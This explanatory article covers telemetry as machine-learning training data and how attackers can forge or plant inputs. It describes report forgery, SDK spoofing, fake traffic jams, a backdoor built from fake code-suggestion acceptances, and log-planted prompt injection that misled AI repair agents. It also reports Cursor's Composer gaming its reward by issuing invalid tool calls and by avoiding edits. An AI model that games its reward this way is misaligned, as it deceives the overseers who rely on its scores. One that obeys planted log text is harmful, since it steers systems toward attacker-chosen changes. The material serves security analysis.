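# Telemetry as training data for machine learning, and the risk of attacker-controlled inputs

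## What telemetry is and how it becomes training data

Telemetry is data that software or a device automatically sends to its maker or operator about its state and use. The word comes from the Greek for "far off" and "measure", and engineers used it for data from weather balloons and spacecraft long before web browsers existed. In software, the program or device that sends the data is called the client, and each message it sends is a report. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, calls its reports pings. Pings are small packets of structured text that contain facts about the computer, such as its operating system and hardware; measurements, such as the largest number of tabs open at once; and events, which record that something happened.

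Reports vary widely in what they record. A browser that crashes can send a report with its version number and where in the code it stopped. A search page reports that a visitor clicked the fourth result instead of the first. Security software on an office laptop sends a record of each process launch, which identifies the program that started and whatever started it. A code editor with an AI assistant reports whether the programmer accepted a suggestion.

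Much of this data is useful without machine learning. Engineers read crash reports to fix crashes, for example. But the same records can also be used as training examples. Mozilla lists add-on recommendation among the uses of its data. The code-hosting company GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from April 24 it would train its models on how people with free and individual plans use Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. The data include "outputs accepted or modified by the user", according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*.

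### How a model learns from reports

In training, a program adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Retraining repeats the process on newer data, usually starting from the current model. Often the outputs have to match labels, which are the answers attached to the examples, such as "spam" for an email or "malicious" for a process launch. When there are no labels, engineers can instead use a reward signal, a number computed from user behaviour that training tries to raise. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give the example of a coding assistant that receives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. This kind of training leads the model to produce more of whatever scored well, without ever showing it the correct completion.

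In federated learning, each client device, such as a phone or laptop, uses its own data to compute a change to the model. It sends that change (a model update) to a server instead of the data, and the server combines updates from many clients. A phone keyboard can learn new slang this way without anyone's messages leaving their phone. However, the operator receives a long list of numbers and cannot look up the text that produced them.

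### One keypress, from the editor to the next model

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, trains its completion model on which suggestions users accept and reject. In October 2025, the team behind RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning (training by reward), rebuilt this training process with open components. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a small change to Continue, an open-source coding assistant for the VS Code editor. The plug-in sends `accepted=True` when the user presses Tab to take a suggestion, and `accepted=False` when the user edits something else or lets ten seconds pass.

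Nothing at this point proves that a person pressed anything. The plug-in runs on the user's computer and its code is public, so a script could send the same message with no editor open.

RLinf's account covers the two ends of the path, the editor and the trainer. Mozilla's detailed public specifications of its own pipeline cover the steps in between. A code editor's reports would pass through somewhat different systems, but the tasks are the same.

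The report first reaches the collection endpoint, the server address that receives reports. Under Mozilla's *Edge Server Specification*, this server accepts a message if the web address it is sent to has the right form and includes a unique document number, and if the message declares its length and is not too large. The server then passes the message on without decompressing or inspecting the body. The specification requires no login and no proof that Firefox produced the message.

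Storage comes next. Mozilla keeps a raw copy for recovery, and a second program, the decoder, does most of the checking. Mozilla's *Decoder Service Specification* sets out the steps:

1. Discard a message whose document number has already come through. This works on a best-effort basis within a ten-minute window.
2. Look up the country from the sender's network address, then drop the address.
3. Compare the content with a list of known bad patterns, and discard the message or blank out fields where one matches.
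4. Check the body against a schema, a formal description of which fields a report may contain and what type of value each one holds.

A message that fails goes to a separate error store. These are sensible checks against broken software. The duplicate check catches a client that resends a report after a network failure, but a sender who makes up a new document number each time will pass it. A schema can require `accepted` to be either true or false, but it cannot check which value is correct. The supporting details also come largely from the sender. The client supplies the date header, and the decoder reads the operating system and application name from the message. Mozilla adds the time of arrival, the rough location and, optionally, a reputation score for the network address. Because the decoder then drops the address, an engineer who builds a training set from the decoded tables cannot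 see which reports came from the same address.

The editor's report needs almost no labelling because it already contains the user's response. A component of RLinf's system converts the user's accept or reject into a reward. The operator assumes that a real user was there and that pressing Tab meant the code was good. The second assumption often fails even without an attacker, because people accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, or answer the phone and let the ten seconds run out. Labels for process launches usually come from a separate source, such as an analyst or an antivirus signature. A dishonest sender then controls the example but not its label, which makes cheating harder.

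The rewarded events then go into a training batch, the group of examples used for one adjustment of the model's weights. In RLinf's design, a receiver buffers incoming events, but no step checks who sent them or how many came from one user. The design also has only one response and one reaction for each piece of code, so the team gave up a popular training method that compares several answers to the same prompt. If a false acceptance arrives, the batch therefore has no other answer to that prompt that might score higher. The team chose a version of an algorithm called PPO, which clips each update so that the model cannot change too much at once. Clipping guards against unstable training, but it works the same way whether or not the events in the batch are forged.

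RLinf then proposes evaluating the new model with an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. The operator deploys the new model if its acceptance rate is higher. This isn't an independent check, because the acceptance rate is also telemetry, from the same kind of client through the same endpoint. An attacker whose clients land in the test group can influence the evaluation as well as the training.

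A fixed test set avoids that problem. RLinf's experiment kept 1,000 Python examples out of training for testing, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, graded each completion from 0 to 10. The average score for a small model rose from 4.532 to 6.897. But the team used an AI grader because it didn't have enough real users, so the result shows that the training machinery works but not how real keypresses, honest or not, would affect it.

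On release, the new weights go back to the server that produces suggestions. Users react to those suggestions, the plug-in reports the reactions, and the loop starts again.

### Poisoning

Poisoning means putting false or crafted data into training to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. In federated learning, an attacker can instead send a harmful model update directly, which the taxonomy calls model poisoning.

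Attackers usually want one of three things. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts attacks by these goals. One goal is general damage, a model that makes more mistakes on everything. With telemetry, an attacker could run thousands of fake clients that report acceptances and rejections at random, until the editor's suggestions get worse for everybody. In an early case recounted by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers in 2008 wrote spam emails full of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter that trained on them began to block mail that people wanted. This kind of damage tends to show up in ordinary accuracy figures.

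Another aim is to make the model misclassify only chosen inputs. Someone planning to release a piece of malware could first run it quietly for weeks on machines that otherwise look healthy, so that a detector trained on their process-launch reports learns to treat it as normal. Attackers can also make a classifier flag legitimate software. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, gives the example of submitting antivirus software as malware so that a classifier learns to flag it. Overall accuracy barely changes in such cases, and Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

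The last is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, in files containing a certain comment, fake clients could accept suggestions that switch off a security check, and reject the same suggestions in all other files, so that the model offers the insecure code wherever that comment appears. A backdoor requires more of the attacker than the other two aims, because the attacker must not only poison the training data but also get the trigger into an input that the finished model reads.

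### Deceiving a finished model

An attacker can also leave training alone and target what a finished model reads at run time. In the older form of this attack, called evasion, a malware author alters a program until the detector passes it. Language models that read logs are exposed to a newer form. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which concerns AI systems that investigate break-ins from cloud records, points out that intruders write part of those records themselves. They choose the names of the files they request and the text with which their software identifies itself, and an accurate log records both exactly. A language model that later reads the log may follow instructions an intruder planted there, which researchers call indirect prompt injection.

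False measurements can do similar harm even when they contain no instructions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and computer systems, lists among its threats a single falsified signal that leads an agent to the wrong diagnosis and then the wrong repair.

No weights change in any of these cases, which matters most during cleanup. If someone removes the planted line from the log, the model's next reading is free of it, though any action the agent has already taken still stands. By contrast, deleting a poisoned report after training does not change the model that learned from it, and everyone who uses that model is exposed until the operator retrains it or goes back to an earlier version. One line of text can cause both problems, since it might mislead an agent, remain in storage, and later enter a training batch.

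The vocabulary is not fully settled. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies "telemetry tampering" as live data poisoning, although the paper expressly excludes attacks on training. Such tampering can really happen. For example, an application might keep a running count of which software libraries worked for its users and recommend those with the highest counts. False reports would distort the count without changing the model. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "poisoning" for the training stage, which keeps correcting such data distinct from repairing a model.

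### How telemetry differs from scraped or purchased data

A company that buys a dataset or copies a large set of web pages can spend a month examining the data before training on it, and the data will not change in the meantime. Telemetry keeps arriving, so an engineer's conclusions about last week's reports may be wrong about today's. An attacker can also send a few reports, see what the next model does, and adjust later reports accordingly.

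Telemetry also comes from machines that the operator does not control. An attacker who wants to poison a model that learns from editor reports can install the editor. Scraped data can be harder to tamper with. In an example from Marshall and colleagues, a company trains its models on oil futures prices copied from a trusted website, and an attacker would first have to break into that website to poison the models. The difference is one of degree, because parts of the public web are also open to tampering. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of some public training datasets.

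Often nobody reviews the data before it changes the model. Once an operator starts RLinf's training process, it receives events, computes rewards and returns new weights automatically. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can ship a new version of its coding agent every five hours and runs automated test suites before each release. Frequent retraining helps a model keep up with drift, which is legitimate change over time in the data it sees. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this retraining in industrial plants, where sensor readings shift as equipment ages and operators regularly retrain their attack detectors on recent readings. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can train the detector to treat such signals as normal, so that the real attack sets off no alarm.

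## What companies gain by training on telemetry

Companies keep retraining on telemetry from machines they do not control because it has advantages that scraped and purchased data mostly lack. It records real work, and users label it unintentionally when they keep or undo a model's output. It is also a few hours old, and competitors without the product cannot collect it. Public figures on the value of this data are scarce, and the most detailed ones come from Cursor.

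### Labels as a by-product of use

Cursor's completion model, Tab, runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson and colleagues report over 400 million requests a day. Labelling that many by hand would take almost 140,000 people, each judging one request every ten seconds for eight hours a day. Many requests produce no visible suggestion, but when one does, the user labels it for free by pressing Tab or continuing to type.

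Cursor wanted to use these labels to reduce interruptions. A model that makes a suggestion at every keystroke will often be wrong, and sometimes nothing in the code shows what the programmer will do next. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot used a separate filter for this. A small statistical model used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid any suggestion that scored under 15%. Cursor instead trained the completion model itself to withhold suggestions, using the rewards for accepted, rejected and withheld suggestions.

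Cursor's example values of 0.75, −0.25 and 0 fix the point at which the model should stay silent. Let p be the probability that the user accepts a suggestion. Showing it earns 0.75 with probability p and −0.25 with probability 1 − p, so the expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so the model does better by showing a suggestion only when p is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. If the reward is a for an acceptance and −b for a rejection, the threshold is b/(a + b). A company that wanted fewer suggestions could set both a and b to 0.5, which would raise the threshold to 0.5. The model isn't given p and has to learn to estimate it from the reports. Cursor's production reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion and for jumps to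 other places in the code.

The model trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes over the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. Programmers got roughly as much useful code as before with far fewer distractions, which is consistent with a model that mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. This improves the product, and the accept-or-reject signal suits that purpose well because users' reactions show which suggestions annoy them.

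### Why the data have to be fresh

Companies usually want fresh telemetry so that their models keep up with changes, such as a new programming library or a new kind of malware. Cursor needs it for a more technical reason, which is that it trains Tab with a policy gradient method. This method samples varied outputs from the model, assigns each a reward, and shifts the model's weights towards the outputs that did well. It gives an unbiased direction for the next adjustment only if the outputs came from the current model, and after each update the existing data come from a slightly different one.

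Cursor has to release each new version of its model to users and wait for them to react, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round in 2025. No vendor could sell this data in advance, because it consists of people's reactions to a model that has only just been created.

In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for the user. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (fragments of text or code) from conversations with the current version. Software turns users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. According to Jackson and colleagues, finishing a cycle in about five hours keeps the data matched, or nearly matched, to the model being trained. Older data would make progress harder and raise the chance that training pushes some behaviour past the point where it helps.

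Cursor A/B tested the result on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The first two differences are small, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The third is larger but only measures speed. Cursor did not publish a comparison with a model trained on week-old reports, so the test supports training on user reactions in general more than it supports five-hour cycles. The argument for such short cycles rests mostly on the mathematics of the method.

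### Real tasks, and two ways around the reward

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments, which Cursor says have worked very well. A company can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the programmer is much harder to simulate because people give vague instructions, change direction and lose patience. Training on live use avoids the errors introduced by models trained to imitate users.

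In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads Composer 2 research at Cursor, says that a model can also sometimes detect that a simulated environment is fake and then try tricks that it would not use in production. Training in production avoids this problem, but Composer still found two tricks that worked there.

Composer works by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to, for example, read a file or run a command. Cursor's pipeline at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer learned to issue invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task. Tab learned to stay silent for the same reason, because zero reward is better than an expected negative one, but Cursor wanted that behavior. Cursor fixed the problem with Composer by counting invalid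 calls as failures.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward in a way that was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it put off risky ones by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but Composer was not penalised for code it did not write, and the reward formula never began to favour editing again. Cursor says the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply without a fix. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the formula.

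Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people with work to do will complain, while a simulation just records a higher score. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. In both cases, however, the reward did not capture what users wanted, and engineers had to step in even though users were present. Neither failure required a dishonest user, because the pipeline's own rules for dropping and scoring reports were enough to teach the model something its makers did not want.

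### Data that competitors cannot buy

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is the most expensive recent acquisition of a company with this kind of data. SpaceX signed a $60 billion all-stock deal for Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The companies completed the deal by mid-August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). The price also covered the product, staff and customers, so it doesn't show how much the telemetry alone was worth. Even if competitors can't buy such a dataset on its own, one of them can buy the whole company.

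According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the developer of Grok, jointly trained the model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, among other material. The Cursor data records how developers and coding agents work with code and software tools. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) says the next version was trained further on anonymized Cursor workflow data to improve its coding.

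If exclusive data give a model an edge, the edge should be largest on work that resembles the data. The published scores loosely fit this prediction. Grok 4.6 scored 70.8% on CursorBench 3.2, a set of tasks modelled on Cursor's own workflows, higher than every other model in the comparison. It scored 26.0% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which consists of hard command-line tasks from many fields, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 43.5%.

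There are two reasons not to rely on that comparison. First, Cursor ran the CursorBench tests itself, and it disclosed that Grok 4.5's training data had accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave that model an advantage of unknown size on an earlier edition of the benchmark. Cursor removed the copy from the data for future models, but Grok 4.6 started from Grok 4.5's weights, as SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) explains, so some of the advantage may have carried over. Second, SpaceXAI made other changes at the same time, giving Grok 4.6 a longer period of supplemental training, a better optimizer and new machine-generated examples. Outsiders cannot tell how much the telemetry contributed without a version that leaves out the Cursor data.

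GitHub's argument for training on Copilot use starts from a trial with employees of its parent company, Microsoft. The first Copilot models learned from public data and hand-written code samples. GitHub then added the employees' interaction data and reports "meaningful improvements, including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages", though it gives no figures. Based on these results, it made its April 2026 policy change, which covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans.

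The policy allows GitHub to collect much more than a yes or no for each suggestion:

- prompts, and the code that Copilot reads along with them
- suggestions that the user accepts or changes
- code around the cursor, comments and documentation
- file names, the layout of the project and how the user moves through it
- use of features such as chat, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings

GitHub does not train on data from Copilot Business and Enterprise customers or from any repository that an enterprise owns. It also does not train on the code stored in private repositories, but if an individual user works on a private project with Copilot switched on, the snippets that Copilot processes can enter training. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, where an opt-out also applies, but it does not pass the data to outside model providers for their own training. GitHub says that opting out stops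 collection from that point forward.

These exclusions make commercial sense, since businesses pay partly for confidentiality. They also mean that the policy covers different people from the Microsoft employees whose data produced the evidence. Those employees are identifiable and have jobs to lose, while anyone can open a free account. Even if every free user is honest, their data may not bring the same improvements, because hobbyists and students write different code from professional engineers.

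### Meta's attempt to record its own staff

Telemetry can record useful behaviour that public datasets rarely capture. The web has many finished documents but few records of the clicks and keystrokes that produced them. Meta tried to collect such records from its own workforce through a programme called the Model Capability Initiative, which it announced to employees in April 2026.

Meta planned to use software on US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots within a designated list of apps and websites. It wanted its AI agents to get better at ordinary tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which the chief technology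 officer, Andrew Bosworth, described the longer-term aim of having agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

Meta could have hired contractors to click through menus, but it tracked its own employees instead. *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that models learn from watching smart people, and that the company's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire for this. Another advantage of training on employee data is that every report would come from a known employee on a company machine, so forging one would carry a personal risk that an anonymous user of a free editor does not face.

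Employees first objected because they could not opt out. More than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap the programme, and some worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta halted the programme. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reported the halt on June 23.

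Meta's programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not cancelled it and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The company has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the recordings, so the programme illustrates why a company might want such data and the problems collecting it can cause, but provides no measured benefit.

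### Security products, phone keyboards and cars

Security companies need telemetry because attackers keep changing their programs, and because detectors need examples of normal activity on many kinds of machine. Microsoft said in its 2025 Digital Defense Report that it processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day. That volume shows why a newcomer would struggle to collect comparable data, although the count includes far more than training examples and doesn't measure how many extra attacks the models catch.

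In 2018, Google researchers compared two versions of a network that predicts the next word in Gboard, the company's phone keyboard. One was trained on a server and the other on users' phones through federated learning. The version trained on phones made better predictions, which the researchers attributed to better data for the task. People write differently in private messages than on public web pages, and only the phones hold those messages.

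Tesla uses its customers' cars to find rare situations. Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, said in a 2021 talk that engineers had written 221 triggers, conditions under which a car would save a short video for training. One was a mismatch between the camera and radar readings. The company gathered a million clips of about ten seconds each. Software could then label each moment in a clip using what happened later. For instance, if the vehicle ahead brakes, the later frames help establish its speed and distance in the earlier ones.

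The later part of a Tesla driving clip contains physical evidence of what was true a few seconds earlier, while pressing Tab to accept a code suggestion provides no evidence about whether the code works.

### Noise, and the gap between accepted and correct

Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's training signal as noisy, even when the data comes from the current model, and say that it takes large batches to see progress.

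If half of an agent's edits normally survive in the user's code, an improvement of 2.28%, read as a relative change, would raise that to 51.14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 30,000 independent edits in each of its two groups. A large company can collect those quickly, but one with 200 users who each produce ten edits a day would need a month, and the model might have changed by then. The benefits of telemetry therefore go mainly to companies that already have many users. Large batches also make careful review impossible, since no team can read billions of tokens every five hours.

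More data will average out random mistakes, but it will not correct a mistake that most users share. Suppose an assistant writes a function that fails to check what a visitor types into a web form. The code runs, the programmer accepts it and it stays in the project for years, so it is a success by both acceptance and persistence. Persistence is the better measure because it excludes code that people accept and then delete, but a security hole can persist because nobody has noticed it. A fall in dissatisfied messages is also ambiguous, since a user who gives up and closes the program sends none. GitHub expects its new data to produce more secure suggestions, but the only improvement it names is a higher acceptance rate, which does not measure security.

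Tasks with checkable answers can partly replace telemetry as training data. For Grok 4.5, Cursor had engineers specify problems along with a way to verify each solution, and groups of AI agents then built and tested the training environments. A verified solution is evidence that the code works, and it doesn't depend on feedback from outside users. But these tasks don't include a real programmer using the product, so Cursor trains on both.

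User feedback may change as agents take on longer jobs. Cursor's Composer currently gets a response within about an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects that users will increasingly leave agents working in the background and return every few hours to judge a finished result. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, trained on how their own people work. Judgements of finished work should be clearer, but there will be fewer of them, and a model for one organization draws on a smaller group of users. Each judgement, honest or forged, would then have more influence on the model.

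## Finding out who can write into the training data

To work out how false judgements could enter training, an operator has to know who can send them, and different people often control different fields of the same report. In a process-launch record, the security software records the time, but the file name and command-line options were chosen by whoever started the program, who may be an intruder. Marshall and colleagues advise reviewers to assume that the training data are already compromised. They also suggest asking who can contribute to the data, which parts outsiders can influence, and how the reviewers themselves would attack such data to harm a competitor.

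### Taking an inventory

An inventory answers these questions one field at a time. An engineer lists every field in a report, including those the server adds on arrival, and records four facts about each:

1. **Who sets the value.** This means whoever decided the value, who is often not the one that wrote it down. In a lawsuit described in AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, Uber alleged that Phunware, which placed ads for it, used scripts to fill in the name of the app where an ad had run, picking false names at random from a list. An engineer would expect that field to come from the app itself.
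2. **What checks it.** A check may show that a value has the right type, that it came from a particular machine, or that it is true. Most checks in a telemetry pipeline are of type, so the entry should state what a check actually proves.
3. **Which model learns from it.** The field may be an input, a label or part of a reward. It may also decide which reports the pipeline discards, and Cursor's experience with invalid tool calls showed that a discarding rule can teach a model bad habits. Data can also pass to other products.
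4. **How often the operator retrains that model.** This limits how long staff have to notice a false report, and how long an attacker waits to see its effect. For a model on a five-hour cycle, both can happen within a working day.

Outsiders can get a value into a report by sending forged reports to the endpoint, altering or taking over a genuine client, using a genuine client to perform misleading actions, or placing text or traffic where a genuine client will record it.

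### Forging reports to the endpoint

A forger can send messages straight to the collection endpoint without a working copy of the product. In *Red Teaming Telemetry Systems* (2020), the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes doing this as part of a red team, a group that attacks an organisation with its permission. The team sent millions of reports that gave the sender's operating system as "Commodore 64", a home computer from 1982. The company's dashboards then showed the Commodore 64 as the most popular system for its software. Rehberger writes that telemetry endpoints often have very weak authentication or none.

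The false reports reached dashboards, and Rehberger does not describe any model that trained on them. To affect a model, the reports would have to enter a training pipeline and pass its cleaning steps, and even a crude filter could drop reports from an operating system that cannot run the software. They would also need to contain something to learn from, such as a label or an accepted suggestion. A model that learned something false about Commodore 64 users would mostly make worse predictions for those users, and the software has none. To change what Windows users get, an attacker would have to send reports that appear to come from Windows, which would also be much harder to spot on a dashboard.

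Advertising fraudsters have learned to forge realistic telemetry because they earn money from each forgery that succeeds. App companies often pay an advertising network for every person who installs their app after seeing an ad. The app includes a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code from another company, which reports each install to a measurement firm. In SDK spoofing, fraudsters send these reports when no one has installed the app.

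In *Andreas Naumann of Adjust* (2018), Naumann, who was head of fraud at the measurement firm Adjust, explains how fraudsters fake app installs. They install the app on their own phone and pass its traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the phone and the server and decrypts the messages. After a few test installs, they can see which parts of a message stay the same and which change. They then send altered copies and watch which ones count as installs. Trial and error works quickly because measurement firms confirm installs almost at once and a message has only a couple of dozen variables.

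Encryption does not prevent this, because the fraudster owns the phone at one end of the connection. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, used the same proxy technique on Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' phones. They then wrote short scripts that imitated the app. One server ran 1,000 virtual cars using 2% of its processor and 11% of its memory, whereas a laptop could run only ten copies of the real app in phone emulators. A single script could also register 1,000 accounts a day. The newest version of Waze required confirmation by text message, but the server still accepted registrations through older versions that did not. An inventory therefore has to cover every version of an endpoint that still works.

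According to Naumann, early forged install reports were easy to catch because they came from data centres and often had nonsense in their fields. Fraudsters then began collecting data from real phones, through apps they controlled or that contained their SDK, until every device field was consistent. Later they also relayed the forged reports through those apps, so that each report came from the phone it described and only the install itself was false.

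GamesBeat's *Adjust says mobile ad fraud rates doubled in the past year* reports that Adjust measured 3.43 billion installs in the first quarter of 2018 and rejected 7.3% of paid installs as fraudulent. SDK spoofing accounted for 37% of the rejections, so forged reports made up about 2.7% of paid installs overall, but as much as 80% in some campaigns. Forged reports would therefore be a small share of the training data for a model trained on all the installs, but could be most of the data for a model trained on a single campaign. Adjust sells fraud protection, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but its count also leaves out any forgeries it missed.

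Adjust's *What is SDK spoofing?* explains that forged traffic often seems to perform well, so marketers may move more of their budget to the source that sends it. A model that sets advertising bids from install reports could make the same mistake without anyone deciding to move the money.

The usual remedy is a signature, a code that the receiver can verify and a forger cannot produce without a secret key. Naumann recommends that the SDK sign each message with a secret and a single-use value. This prevents simple copying, but a fraudster can take apart the app that contains the secret, so Naumann also advises changing the secret between versions. Apple keeps the signing key out of the advertiser's app. In *Verifying a postback*, Apple tells advertising networks to count an install report only if it has a valid Apple signature and an identifier they have not seen before. Apple lists separate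 keys there for test reports, which developers can generate from a phone's settings. A server that accepted any of Apple's keys would count those test reports as real installs.

### Altering or taking over a genuine client

Some false reports come from real installations on users' devices. A computer's owner can change the programs that run on it, and for an open-source code editor that may take only a one-line edit. A supplier can also introduce the change. In December 2018, Kleidermacher announced in *Tackling ads abuse in apps and SDKs* that Google had removed two apps from its store for falsely claiming credit for installs. Google had also found evidence of the practice in three advertising networks' SDKs. It gave developers who used those SDKs a short period to remove them because it believed most had not known about the practice.

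*Dissecting Click Fraud Autonomy in the Wild* (2021) describes an SDK that tapped an ad again whenever a user tapped it, so the advertiser received two clicks. The researchers found it in 43 of the 120,000 apps they examined, and those apps had 270 million installations in total. A model trained on clicks from these apps would get one false example for every true one. Blocking suspicious devices would not help, since the phones belonged to ordinary people who really had tapped the ad. Looking for two clicks on the same ad in quick succession might help, but the SDK's maker could evade that check by adding a delay.

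App developers may have no part in such fraud. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) reports that three security experts reverse-engineered 100 apps, picked at random from those a detection tool had flagged for ad fraud, and found the fraudulent code in an advertising SDK in every case. The SDKs' documentation described no way for developers to control it. The value of a field in the inventory may therefore depend on a company that neither the operator nor the app's developer thought to ask about.

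Attestation is a signed statement from hardware or an operating system that a client is genuine and unmodified. It can expose an altered copy of an app, but it would not expose the double-clicking SDK, because the developer included that code in the official version.

### Performing misleading actions with a genuine client

An attacker can also run unmodified software and feed it misleading behaviour. The artist Simon Weckert put 99 second-hand smartphones in a handcart and had someone pull it through Berlin while they all ran Google Maps. The app showed a traffic jam on an empty street. Weckert later said that each phone had its own SIM card and was navigating, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). The jam disappeared if the cart stopped or a single vehicle drove past at normal speed. Google did not dispute the account, and one of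 its Maps engineers wrote that he believed the trick was possible.

The phones were in that street and moving at walking pace, so every position they reported was true. Google wrongly assumed that each phone represented a car, and signing each report would not have corrected that assumption.

An attacker can also fake traffic with software instead of a handcart. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) describes how researchers created fake traffic jams on Waze by using the legitimate app with false GPS positions. They didn't need to decipher any messages, and they point out that a more secure protocol would not stop the attack. Instead, they propose checking positions against data from the phone company and looking for unusual behaviour. Wang and colleagues also ran the real app in an emulator and found that one slow virtual car could create a jam on a road with no other Waze users. This worked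 on all 18 other roads they tried, in five US states and Canada.

On busier roads, an attacker has to outvote real drivers. Wang and colleagues sent groups of slow and fast virtual cars down the same road and worked out how Waze combined their speeds. If the larger group has N cars travelling at speed V, the smaller group has n cars, and the average speed of all the cars is A, their formula for the speed that Waze displays is

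(N × V + n × A) / (N + n)

Suppose three fake cars travel along a highway at 10 mph while one real driver passes at 65 mph. The average is 23.75 mph, but the formula gives 13.4 mph, far below the 40 mph at which Waze marked a highway as congested. With one fake car and three real drivers, the average is 51.25 mph and the formula gives 61.6 mph. The formula favours the majority, which protects a busy road from a single fake car but gives an attacker who controls most of the cars more influence than a plain average would.

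These experiments changed live maps but did not retrain any model. If a company stored the speeds and used them to train a traffic prediction model, the fake jam would become training data, although one jam in the middle of the night would have little effect compared with months of ordinary driving. False data can also spread between services. Wang and colleagues found that fake accidents reported on Waze appeared on Google Maps within about two minutes, without any verification, but fake congestion did not.

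A malware author who quietly runs a program on healthy-looking laptops before releasing it uses the same route. The reports are accurate, but the operator draws the wrong conclusion from them.

### Placing text or traffic where a genuine client will record it

An attacker may not need to run a telemetry client if someone else's client records what the attacker does. For example, a web server's log of failed requests usually contains text that visitors sent. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues used text logged this way to mislead AI agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems.

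In one demonstration, an attacker sent a social network a request to follow a nonexistent user. In place of the username, the attacker put a sentence that blamed the site's errors on an outdated web server and recommended an upgrade from a software source the attacker controlled. The site logged the failed request, including the sentence. Many more bad requests set off an alert, which prompted the repair agent to read the log. The agent accepted the explanation and recommended the attacker's upgrade. It also added the server's exact version number, which was not in the planted sentence and made the false diagnosis more convincing.

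The researchers tried 36 combinations of application, agent, language model and malicious repair, five times each. The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials. Another language model graded the trials, and the researchers checked about 20 of its verdicts and found them correct. Ordinary prompt injections all failed in a separate test, so disguising the attack as a diagnosis mattered. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models. GPT-4.1 was harder to fool, and newer models may resist better.

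This attack works at run time, not through training. It would become poisoning only if the company later trained a model on those logs or on the agent's past repairs. A repair that closed the alert could then enter the training data as a success.

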